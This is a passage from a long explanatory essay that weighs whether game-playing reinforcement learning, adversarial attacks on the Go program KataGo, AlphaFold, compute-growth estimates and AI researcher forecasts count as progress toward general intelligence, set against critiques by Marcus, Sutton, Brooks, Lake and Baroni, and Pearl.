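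He had a further objection that doesn't depend on what counts as innate. Success at Go, chess and shogi shows that the method suits two-player games without chance or hidden information, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. It may not suit games like Diplomacy, where players form alliances, let alone tasks outside games. People who know a game can also play it on a board of another shape or try to lose on purpose, but AlphaZero would have to train again, much like DQN when the goal of Frostbite changes.

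DeepMind's next program, MuZero, removed one of the largest items on Marcus's list, the rules of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues presented it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019). AlphaZero needs the rules to compute what position follows a move, but MuZero learns a world model, as DreamerV3 later did, and searches through the model's predictions instead. The model's internal representation doesn't have to describe the board in a way a person would recognise, as long as it leads to accurate predictions of rewards, good moves and results.

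MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set records on the Atari collection. Marcus had guessed that a system for both kinds of game would need more innate machinery than either AlphaZero or DQN. He was probably wrong, since MuZero had more than DQN because it kept the tree search, but arguably less than AlphaZero. Still, MuZero is only partial evidence against the need for innate machinery. Its designers built in the search and the convolutional filters, the environment supplied the legal moves in the actual position, and each game required training a new network.

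### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Go and chess, both players see the whole board and take turns. Two projects applied self-play to video games that professionals play for prize money, in which opponents act simultaneously and much of the map is hidden.

In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base, usually over about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which consisted of five copies of one network, each controlling one character. It used a standard learning method without tree search, and most of the novelty was in the scale. Over ten months of training, it accumulated about 45,000 years of play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games.

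The teams played a restricted version of the game, however. They chose from 17 of more than a hundred characters, and OpenAI excluded some items, including ones that let a player control several units at once. The network received a long list of facts about the game, such as the health and position of every visible unit, instead of the images on the screen. OpenAI's engineers also wrote a detailed system of intermediate rewards, because it is hard to tell from a win or a loss after 45 minutes which of thousands of actions mattered.

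DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and scouts for the enemy. In December 2018, an early version beat two professionals 5–0 each, but it played only one of the game's three races, on one map. It could also take in everything visible on the map at once, whereas a person has to move a camera. One of the professionals later beat a version that used a camera.

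The final version had fewer advantages. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that it used a camera-like view, had a limit on how fast it could act, and played all three races on the game's public servers, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players. Unlike AlphaZero, it started by imitating human games, because random play in StarCraft almost never produces a sensible strategy. DeepMind trained a separate network for each race.

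These results weaken one of Marcus's objections, because reinforcement learning turned out to work in long games with hidden information. They don't show that the systems could transfer what they learned to other tasks. If anything, they made the criticism about sample efficiency look stronger, since OpenAI Five trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota, more than a hundred times as much as any player on OG had played.

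AlphaStar's training also dealt with a weakness of self-play. A program that practises only against itself may cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, with each new one beating the last but losing to an older one. DeepMind therefore trained additional agents, called exploiters, to find flaws in the main players, and then had the main players practise against them. Go programs had no such training partners, and many people assumed they didn't need them.

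### How to beat a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption on KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, which learned from self-play much as AlphaZero did. The attacking program also used a neural network and tree search, but it played all its training games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. During a game, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

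The attacker's first trick exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker secured one corner and scattered a few doomed stones across the area KataGo controlled. Human players would agree to ignore such stones, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained with, an area containing enemy stones counts for neither player. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker then passed and won on points. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training.

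Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule that prevented early passing and repeated the experiment. The new attacker exploited a more serious flaw. It got KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded the ring and captured all of it. A beginner could see the danger coming, but KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. The attacker won all 1,048 games when this version of KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes it much stronger than any person. The attacker still won 72% of games against the original KataGo running 10 million simulations per move.

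The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is a poor player that amateurs can beat. People can also learn the ring attack and carry it out without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, used it to beat superhuman programs consistently. The attack also works on other Go programs without further training, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

In KataGo's defence, the attackers could consult a frozen copy of it as often as they liked, and the ring attack took up to 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A human champion might also have habits that an opponent could exploit after millions of games against a frozen copy of them. But a champion who lost to a ring would understand what had gone wrong after looking at the board, because checking whether a group still touches an empty point is one of the first things Go players learn. KataGo probably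 never learned to do this for large rings, because copies of KataGo seldom make them when they play each other. Its average score, like those of the image classifiers, was a poor guide to what it had learned.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The first trained KataGo on positions that people had constructed to contain the ring attack. The second trained a new attacker and retrained the defender in each of several rounds, much like AlphaStar's training against exploiters. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design that language models use, in case the convolutional filters' focus on small neighbourhoods caused the weakness. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new attacker trained to beat it. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring. The retrained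 programs could handle rings like those they had practised on but still lost to others, whereas a person who has understood the trick once can recognise it anywhere on the board.

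## Why these results were taken as progress toward general intelligence

By the time the ring attack on KataGo became public in 2022, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had spent years arguing that results like AlphaGo's were steps toward AGI, and companies had invested heavily in the idea. The researchers relied on several arguments, and the objections weaken some more than others.

### Laboratories that aimed at general intelligence

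*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes those who wanted to pursue general AI directly as a small minority in the field. DeepMind belonged to that minority. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010 and described their mission as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million, when its main public result was the paper on seven Atari games.

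OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers. In its April 2018 charter, it said it would try to build safe AGI itself, but would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. It promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to AGI first. OpenAI also expected to need substantial resources. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018.

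This money paid for experiments that universities couldn't afford, but it isn't evidence that AGI was close. Both laboratories needed it, which gave them a reason to present game results as milestones. Even so, their leaders could be cautious. In December 2018, the month DeepMind published AlphaZero's longer match with Stockfish, VentureBeat reported that Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton both thought AGI was nowhere close.

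### One method in many domains

The simplest argument for hope was that the same methods worked on very different tasks. Convolutional networks classified photographs, played Atari games and judged Go positions, and AlphaZero's training procedure worked for Go, chess and shogi. Such methods probably exploit something these tasks share with many others, so they should keep working as people try them on more tasks. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument for reinforcement learning, and adds the example of robots that learned to separate objects and adjust their grip when rewarded only for successful grasps.

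But these areas were similar in that each had a clear score, and nearly all had either a perfect simulator to practise in or a huge set of labelled examples. Most jobs have neither. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are far narrower than the environments animals and people live in. The method's success across these areas was therefore a good reason to expect it to work on more tasks with clear scores and plentiful practice, but a weaker reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

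### Better results with less human knowledge

Each successive DeepMind board-game program had less human knowledge built in. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, AlphaZero made no use of the symmetries of the Go board, and MuZero had no built-in copy of the rules, yet none of them played worse as a result. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described the same pattern across 70 years of AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019).

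Rich Sutton says in "The Bitter Lesson" that researchers keep building their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method that uses far more computation. He attributes this to computation getting exponentially cheaper while researchers choose their methods as if the amount available were fixed. That amount is roughly fixed over a single project, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve.

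Sutton's examples of general methods beating built-in human knowledge include chess and Go. In a speech-recognition contest of the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, convolutional networks replaced hand-written descriptions of edges. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two kinds of method that keep improving with more computation. He thinks the contents of minds are too complex to write down, so people should build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

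Applying this history to AGI also requires assuming that general intelligence is another problem that search and learning can solve with enough computation. It is easy to tell which program did better in all of Sutton's examples, but much harder to tell which of two programs has better common sense.

Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), arguing that human work had only shifted to other tasks. People designed the convolutional filters so that a network would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Learning this from data would have taken many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose each network's structure, label its training data and design special chips to run it. Brooks calls ignoring this work "sleight of hand." He adds that people often need only a handful of examples where networks need millions, that Moore's law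 (the regular doubling of what fits on a chip) is slowing, and that a self-driving car's computers use about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20.

One of his examples is a network that read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign, which he blames on the network's lack of a built-in sense of colour. But researchers had calculated where to put the tape to fool the network, so this is another adversarial example, and a better sense of colour might not have prevented it.

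Sutton acknowledges that vision networks still rely on convolution, so part of the dispute is about how much built-in knowledge is too much. Brooks is right that the human work did not disappear, but for general intelligence it matters whether that work carries over to other tasks. A formula for scoring chess positions is useless outside chess, while the same kind of convolutional filter worked for photographs, Atari games and Go. In 2020 a Google team built a network without these filters. It matched the best convolutional networks after training on about 300 million labelled pictures, but did worse than them when trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million. This supports Sutton's claim that computation and data can replace built-in knowledge, and also Brooks's claim that the replacement takes a great deal of both.

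### The growth of computing power

Sutton's argument depends on computation continuing to grow, which OpenAI had tried to measure the year before. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimates that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Its unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that does $10^{15}$ operations a second for a whole day. For AlexNet, which trained on two chips for about five and a half days, OpenAI assumed that the chips ran at a third of their top speed:

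$$2 \times 0.00158 \times 5.5 \times 0.33 \approx 0.0057 \text{ petaflop/s-days}$$

Training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet. If computation had doubled every two years, as under Moore's law, the increase would have been about sevenfold. However, landmark results didn't always require so much computation. OpenAI counted the additions and multiplications involved in training and estimated that DQN's first version needed only about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's computation.

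Hopeful readers could infer that performance would keep rising with computation, perhaps all the way to AGI. OpenAI was more careful, saying that more computation seemed to improve results predictably "within many current domains" but sometimes only exposed the faults of existing algorithms. It also said that no one could tell from past growth how long the trend would last, but that it would be a mistake to be sure it would end soon.

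According to OpenAI, the growth came mainly from buying more chips and using them at once. Sutton's explanation, that computation gets cheaper, therefore accounts for only a small part of it, and spending can't grow so fast for long. Within two months, Carey (2018) warned that the largest experiments would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. If chips got no cheaper, a $5 million cluster that grew tenfold every year would cost $1 trillion after a little over five years.

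Later studies found slower growth in the computation used to train AI systems. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. It also describes Lyzhov's finding that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero.

| Period | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
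|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | Sevilla and colleagues | 21.3 months | 1.5× |
| 2012–2018, largest runs | OpenAI | 3.4 months | 12× |
| 2018–2020, largest runs | Lyzhov | over 2 years | under 1.4× |
| 2010–2022, ordinary systems | Sevilla and colleagues | 5.7 months | 4.3× |
| 2015–2022, very large systems | Sevilla and colleagues | 9.9 months | 2.3× |

Sevilla and colleagues think the earlier estimates disagree because each fitted a single trend to a few systems. In late 2015, companies began training models that used about a hundred times as much computation as ordinary ones, starting with AlphaGo. A trend line drawn through that jump looks very steep, while one that starts just after it looks nearly flat. Sevilla and colleagues decided which systems counted as very large partly by intuition, and say they are not confident in that choice. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that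 computation for the leading models was growing four to five times a year. The rate OpenAI had estimated was too high to last, but OpenAI was right that rapid growth would continue.

Better algorithms also reduced the computation needed for a given result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero, a year later, needed an eighth of the computation to reach AlphaGo Zero's level. This makes the outlook for AI better than one based on the hardware trend alone, but the reduction came from human ingenuity, which Brooks said Sutton had left out.

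Some people linked computation to general intelligence by comparing machines with the brain. *On AI and Compute* describes a milestone proposed by Carey, the point when a project can afford as much computation as a human brain performs in 18 years. A machine with that much computation should match an 18-year-old if its algorithms are as good as the brain's, but that condition assumes most of what critics dispute. More computation also does not always fix a flaw in what a system has learned. For example, the Go program KataGo still lost most of its games to the ring attack even with an enormous amount of search.

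### Reward as the source of every ability

In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver, Sutton and colleagues hypothesised that all the abilities we associate with intelligence serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. If so, designers would not need to set perception, memory or social skill as separate goals. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would have to tell dirty dishes from clean ones and persuade small children to make less mess.

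Silver and colleagues suggest that maximising one reward in an environment as rich as the natural world could produce general intelligence. Their main precedent is Go. Researchers used to work separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had trouble combining them. AlphaZero learned all of these together just from winning and losing. Legg and Hutter had defined general intelligence by success in many environments, but on this view one environment could suffice if it is complex enough.

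Part of this thesis is close to true by definition. If nothing can master an environment without perception and memory, then whatever masters it has both. This may be why Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calls the thesis so vague that it is almost meaningless. The thesis also predicts that a powerful learner in a rich environment would acquire these abilities by trial and error, which could turn out to be false. Silver and colleagues call this a conjecture and offer no guarantee about how much experience it would take. They also accept that a newborn gazelle may need to know how to escape a lion before it has had a chance to learn, and say that a machine's designers would have to supply such knowledge, which is close to Marcus's case for innate machinery.

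*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) accepts that agents maximise reward but denies that a single number can represent it. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and safety. If its reward is a weighted average of these scores, the balanced route always earns 4 and the better of the other two earns at least 5, so no weighting makes the robot choose the balanced route, although many owners would prefer it.

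The designer could instead make the reward equal to the lower of the two scores, which would favour the balanced route. But the owner may later care more about speed, and a robot that has only received the combined number would lack the information to work out how to change its behaviour. If it had learned about speed and safety separately, it could adjust almost at once. DQN would have the same trouble with the alternative goals in Frostbite. However, separate rewards help only with goals that someone thought to include, and a list of rewards for Frostbite would probably not have included touching every floe exactly once.

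Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals have many drives, which work on different timescales, such as pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait. Yet they agree that evolution has a single objective, reproduction. This seems to help Silver and colleagues, because a process with one objective did produce general intelligence, even if it took hundreds of millions of years and the resulting animals have many goals. Finally, Vamplew and colleagues object that even if one reward could produce AGI, they think the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be unacceptable. That is a reason not to build AGI this way, but it doesn't count against the prediction that the method would work.

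### AlphaFold

Most of the evidence so far came from games, and sceptics could reasonably ask whether the methods were useful for anything else. DeepMind's best answer was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict shapes that laboratories have determined but not yet published.

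DeepMind's AlphaFold won the CASP protein-structure prediction contest in December 2018. Demis Hassabis told the Guardian that DeepMind's aim had always been to develop algorithms for problems like protein folding, not to crack Go or Atari. He called the win a first step and said they had not solved the problem. In the 2020 contest, a redesigned version had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory methods. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

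The 2020 version of AlphaFold starts by looking up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one often requires a compensating change at the other. The network refines its estimates of how every pair of positions is related and then places the atoms in space. It trained on about 170,000 protein shapes that biologists had worked out over decades.

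Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaFold doesn't learn by reinforcement or self-play, and its designers built in a good deal of knowledge about evolution and the geometry of proteins. This fits Brooks's view better than Sutton's, although AlphaFold 3, in 2024, dropped some of the special geometry and covered more kinds of molecule. AlphaFold is strong evidence that deep learning can be good at more than games, but much weaker evidence of progress toward AGI, because it can only predict molecular structures. It also suggests that narrow systems could provide some of the scientific benefits people hoped to get from AGI.

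### What surveyed researchers expected

The people who made these arguments mostly worked at the laboratories that would benefit from them, but other researchers commonly expected human-level machines within a few decades even before DQN and AlphaGo appeared. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people when there would be an even chance of a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 among the 170 who replied, and 2050 among the most-cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. When asked which approaches might contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% neural networks.

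*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey went to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied. Respondents who were asked about tasks gave a combined forecast of an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Those who were asked the same about occupations gave 122 years. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second forecast should not have been later than the first, but it was 77 years later. Forecasts also differed by where researchers had taken their first degrees, with 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

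People can now check some of the forecasts in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Respondents expected a system to beat professional testers on all Atari games by about 2025, and Agent57 arguably did so in 2020. They expected machines to write good high-school history essays by 2026, and language models could do this by about 2023. They expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050, but in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with 90 for the best student. They also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by 2022, which did not happen.

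AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016 survey, has repeated it three times. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the dates for the whole series. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey from late 2019.

| Survey taken | What the machines can do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
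| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task people can do | 2060 |
| 2022 | As in 2016 | 2059 |
| 2023 | As in 2016 | 2047 |
| Late 2024 (published September 2026) | As in 2016 | 2042 |

The task in the 2016 survey was much harder than in the first survey, so the later date doesn't mean that AlphaGo made researchers more pessimistic. But the forecasts then hardly moved for six years, despite AlphaZero, AlphaStar and AlphaFold. The large change came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. So the results that DeepMind and OpenAI treated as steps toward AGI don't seem to have changed the wider field's expectations much. AlphaGo's win might have influenced the 2016 answers, though, and no earlier survey had the same question to compare them with.

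The results of these surveys also depend on who answers. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three conferences in 2018, and those at a meeting on human-level AI gave earlier dates than the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field. The latest AI Impacts survey may instead underrepresent them. According to Portfolio, it was based on 1,580 answers from invitations sent to 19,874 addresses, and probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find respondents.

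Answers to the same question, repeated over the years, show that opinion in the field has clearly moved toward earlier dates. The dates themselves are much less reliable, because they depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the latest survey, the date for an even chance of machines being able to do every occupation was 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. That change in wording moved the date nearly three times as much as eight years of progress in AI did.

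## Objections about rules, causes and common sense, from 2017

Most of the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected human-level machines eventually, and many expected them within their lifetimes. Over the next two years, several critics argued that deep learning could not get there by itself, however much data and computation it had. Marcus made the broadest case. His 2018 essay lists ten concerns, all but one of them qualified with the words "thus far":

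1. Deep learning needs far more data than people do.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers poorly, as in the altered versions of Breakout.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside another clause.
4. It struggles to draw conclusions that a text leaves unstated.
5. Nobody can easily tell how a network with millions of weights reaches its answers.
6. Researchers rarely combine it with existing knowledge, so a network that predicts whether a tower of blocks will fall has to work out the physics from pixels.
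7. It has no built-in way to tell causes from correlations.
8. It assumes a stable world, which suits Go better than politics or economics.
9. Its answers are often good approximations, but people can't fully trust them because networks are easy to fool.
10. It is hard to engineer with, since nobody can guarantee that a network that works in one setting will work in another.

Marcus traced many of these to one problem, that networks do well on cases close to their training data and break down further out. He wanted to keep deep learning but combine it with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to variables. The equation $f = ma$ works for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried, and a line of computer code works in the same way. Symbolic programs had often been brittle when used alone, so in a hybrid the networks would handle perception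 and the symbolic programs would handle reasoning. AlphaGo, which combined networks with hand-written search, was arguably such a hybrid already.

### Copying numbers

The case for symbols rests partly on an experiment Marcus ran in 1997. He trained small networks to output whatever number they received, so that $f(x) = x$. The numbers were in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and the training examples were all even. The networks learned to copy those numbers and some new even numbers, such as 6 and 14, but they failed on every odd number, outputting 14 when given 15, for example.

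In binary, even numbers all end in 0, so the right output for the last digit was 0 in every training example. The network could get that digit right by always answering 0. Its weights from the last input unit never changed during training, because an input of 0 has no effect on the error. When the network received 15, or 1111, it copied the first three digits and put 0 at the end, giving 1110, or 14.

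"Copy the number" and "copy the number but end with 0" fit the even numbers equally well. People prefer the first rule because it is simpler, much as they continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The network learned the output for each digit separately, so it did not favour the simpler rule. Marcus reports that extra units and layers didn't help, nor did earlier training on odd numbers in a different context.

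A network that used the same weights for every digit probably would have learned to copy the last digit from its practice on the others. Convolutional filters share weights across a picture in this way, and Marcus accepts that they solve the problem for objects that move around. But he objects that somebody had to build in that particular solution, and that deep learning had no general one.

### SCAN and the argument about language

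The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had made a related argument about language in 1988. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They thought this was because the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts according to rules. Neural networks learn associations, so a network could master one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks were not plausible models of the mind. Defenders of networks replied that people follow rules less strictly than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed, or that better designs would do what simple networks could not. Tests over the next thirty years gave mixed results.

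Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tried the argument on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation. They wrote a miniature language called SCAN, in which 13 words combine into 20,910 commands. The network has to translate each command into a series of actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, for example, and "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the networks and changed which commands they held back for the test:

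| Commands in training | Commands in the test | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Those needing up to 22 actions | Those needing 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and all commands for other actions | Combinations such as "turn left twice" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" by itself, and all commands for other actions | Combinations such as "jump twice" | 1.2% |

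The first result is impressive, and the network still got about 93% of test commands right when it was trained on just 4% of the commands. But a random split tests little that is new, because nearly every part of a test command has appeared in a similar context in training. The fourth test is the most relevant to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The network had seen "run", "run twice" and "jump" in training, but it could not carry out "jump twice".

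"Turn left" was easier because the turning action also occurred in other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas the jumping action occurred only as the answer to the single word "jump". Lake and Baroni compared the lists of numbers the network computed for each command, using a similarity score on which 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. "Run" and "look" scored 0.73. The closest match for "jump" scored 0.15, so what the network had learned about running did not help with jumping. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) describes this as fuzzy generalization based on similarity, which works unless a task requires a rule.

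The networks also made strange mistakes. One correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left", though it is hard to imagine a person who understands only the first. The network improved when its training included combinations with "jump", which a person would not need. With 8 combinations it got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small English-to-French translator. After training that repeated the made-up sentence "I am daxy" 1,000 times, it correctly translated only one of eight simple variations such as "you are daxy".

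Some of this depended on details. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) reports that well-tuned networks generalized to some degree on SCAN, and that simpler ones did better. The test with "jump" may also have been unfair, because the network had little evidence that the word was a verb like "run". *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore used familiar words in new arrangements, such as "jump around right", and the recurrent networks still failed. Convolutional networks did better, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), but their errors followed no pattern, which suggests that they hadn't fully learned any of the rules either.

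### Teaching a network to combine words

The best reply came from the same two people, in Lake and Baroni (2023), *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They kept an ordinary network design, the transformer, but changed its training tasks. Each of the 100,000 tasks had its own small invented language. In a similar language that they kept for the test, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" means three red circles. "Kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue and then red. In every task, the network received some examples from the language and had to work out what new phrases meant.

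Word meanings changed from task to task, so memorizing what "dax" meant did not help. To do well, the network had to work out what each word meant from the examples it was given and combine the meanings. After training, its weights stayed fixed, and it handled new languages by in-context learning.

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of puzzle. People gave the answer implied by the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time when it answered with the same kind of variability. Both made some of the same mistakes, such as treating every word as the name of a single circle, though Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the network's training. So the critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn were partly right that people don't follow rules perfectly.

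For SCAN, Lake and Baroni trained the network on versions of the language in which words of the same type had swapped meanings. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for an otherwise similar transformer without this practice. The practice was fairly generous help, since swapping verbs comes close to supplying the rule that all verbs work alike. On the test with longer action sequences, the network's error rate was still 100%. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works when a new task resembles the practice tasks, even if its words and phrases are new, but that it won't by itself extend to other kinds of task.

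In 2022, researchers at Google had already used another method to get a version of GPT-3 to solve at least 99% of the length test. They gave the model 14 worked examples and had it break each command into shorter ones before translating it.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that neural networks can't combine known parts systematically therefore looks wrong, at least for small languages like these. Marcus's hybrid wasn't necessary either, because the transformer had no added symbolic machinery. But networks still don't acquire this skill from ordinary training on a small set of examples. Researchers had to design practice for it or use a model already trained on a large part of the web. Lake and Baroni leave open whether people acquire the skill similarly, through years of learning new words, though they note that children get better at word learning as they grow.

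### Seeing, doing and imagining

Marcus gave causation only a paragraph, but Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, thought it was the main obstacle. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels. The first is about seeing, such as what a doctor can learn about a disease from a symptom. The second is about doing, such as whether a headache will go away if I take an aspirin. The third is about imagining, such as whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. His main claim is that information from one level isn't enough to answer questions from a higher one.

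Suppose an ice-cream van visits a beach. Let $Z$ be 1 on hot days, which are half of all days. Let $X$ be 1 when the van comes, which it does on 90% of hot days and 10% of the others. Let $Y$ be 1 when somebody gets sunburnt, with a probability of 0.8 on hot days and 0.2 on the rest. The van has no effect on sunburn. But someone who sees the van can infer that the day is probably hot:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid X{=}1) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

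Now suppose the council orders the van to come every day. Its arrival no longer says anything about the weather, so hot and cool days count equally:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.50$$

The notation $do(X{=}1)$ means somebody sets $X$ to 1 from outside. Forcing the van to stay away also gives a sunburn probability of 0.50. A network that has learned to predict sunburn from the van would correctly predict 74% while the van's visits depend on the weather, but that prediction would be wrong once the council controls them.

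More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Imagine another beach where the van really does cause sunburn, perhaps because people queue for it in the sun, and the risk is 74% with the van and 26% without it. Records of vans and sunburn would look the same at both beaches, however long anyone kept them, but the council's order would have different effects. To get the right answer from records, one has to know that the weather affects both and have records of the weather as well. One can then use the formula

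$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z{=}z) \, P(Z{=}z)$$

which is how the 0.50 arises. The formula itself comes from an assumption about causes, and Pearl points out that the data in such a case can't confirm or refute that assumption.

Experiments answer questions about doing, but they cannot always answer questions about imagining, such as whether a patient who recovered with a drug would have recovered without it. Suppose a trial finds that half of the patients given the drug recover, as do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, in which case the patient would have recovered anyway. Or it may cure half of patients and prevent the other half from recovering, in which case the patient would have stayed ill without it. The trial results would be the same either way, and nobody can run the trial again on the same person to find out which is true.

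Pearl said that learning systems, including deep networks, worked almost entirely at the level of seeing and so could not be the basis for human-level AI. The computer scientist Adnan Darwiche made a similar distinction between fitting functions and having models. A fitted function might predict from past data that a fire alarm sounds when there is a fire. Someone with a model of the alarm knows that smoke triggers it, and so expects that a guest's cigarette could set it off, even if that has never happened before.

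Darwiche thought the successes of deep learning had shown that many tasks that seemed to need understanding, such as rough translation of web pages, needed only a function small enough for a network to represent. He also thought people had become content with easier goals, such as giving a reader who knows no French the gist of a page. Whether a function alone could play Go well, without search, was still an open question. AlphaGo Zero's network turned out to play well by itself, although it had learned from search. So it was hard to tell in advance which tasks would need a model.

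### Agents that act

Pearl's claim is weaker when applied to reinforcement learning, because those systems act as well as observe. DQN chooses its own moves and sees what follows, which is a form of experiment. Pearl says that children learn about interventions by playing with things, and that planning programs learn about them by using the actions they have. But an agent learns only about the interventions it can make. An Atari agent that can only move the paddle sideways can't find out what would happen if somebody raised the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen, and the Breakout agent failed when those changes were made.

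Two theorems from Google DeepMind make the connection between ability and causal knowledge more exact. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes good decisions even after the world changes, those decisions, taken together, contain an approximate causal model of the world. The better the decisions, the more accurate the model.

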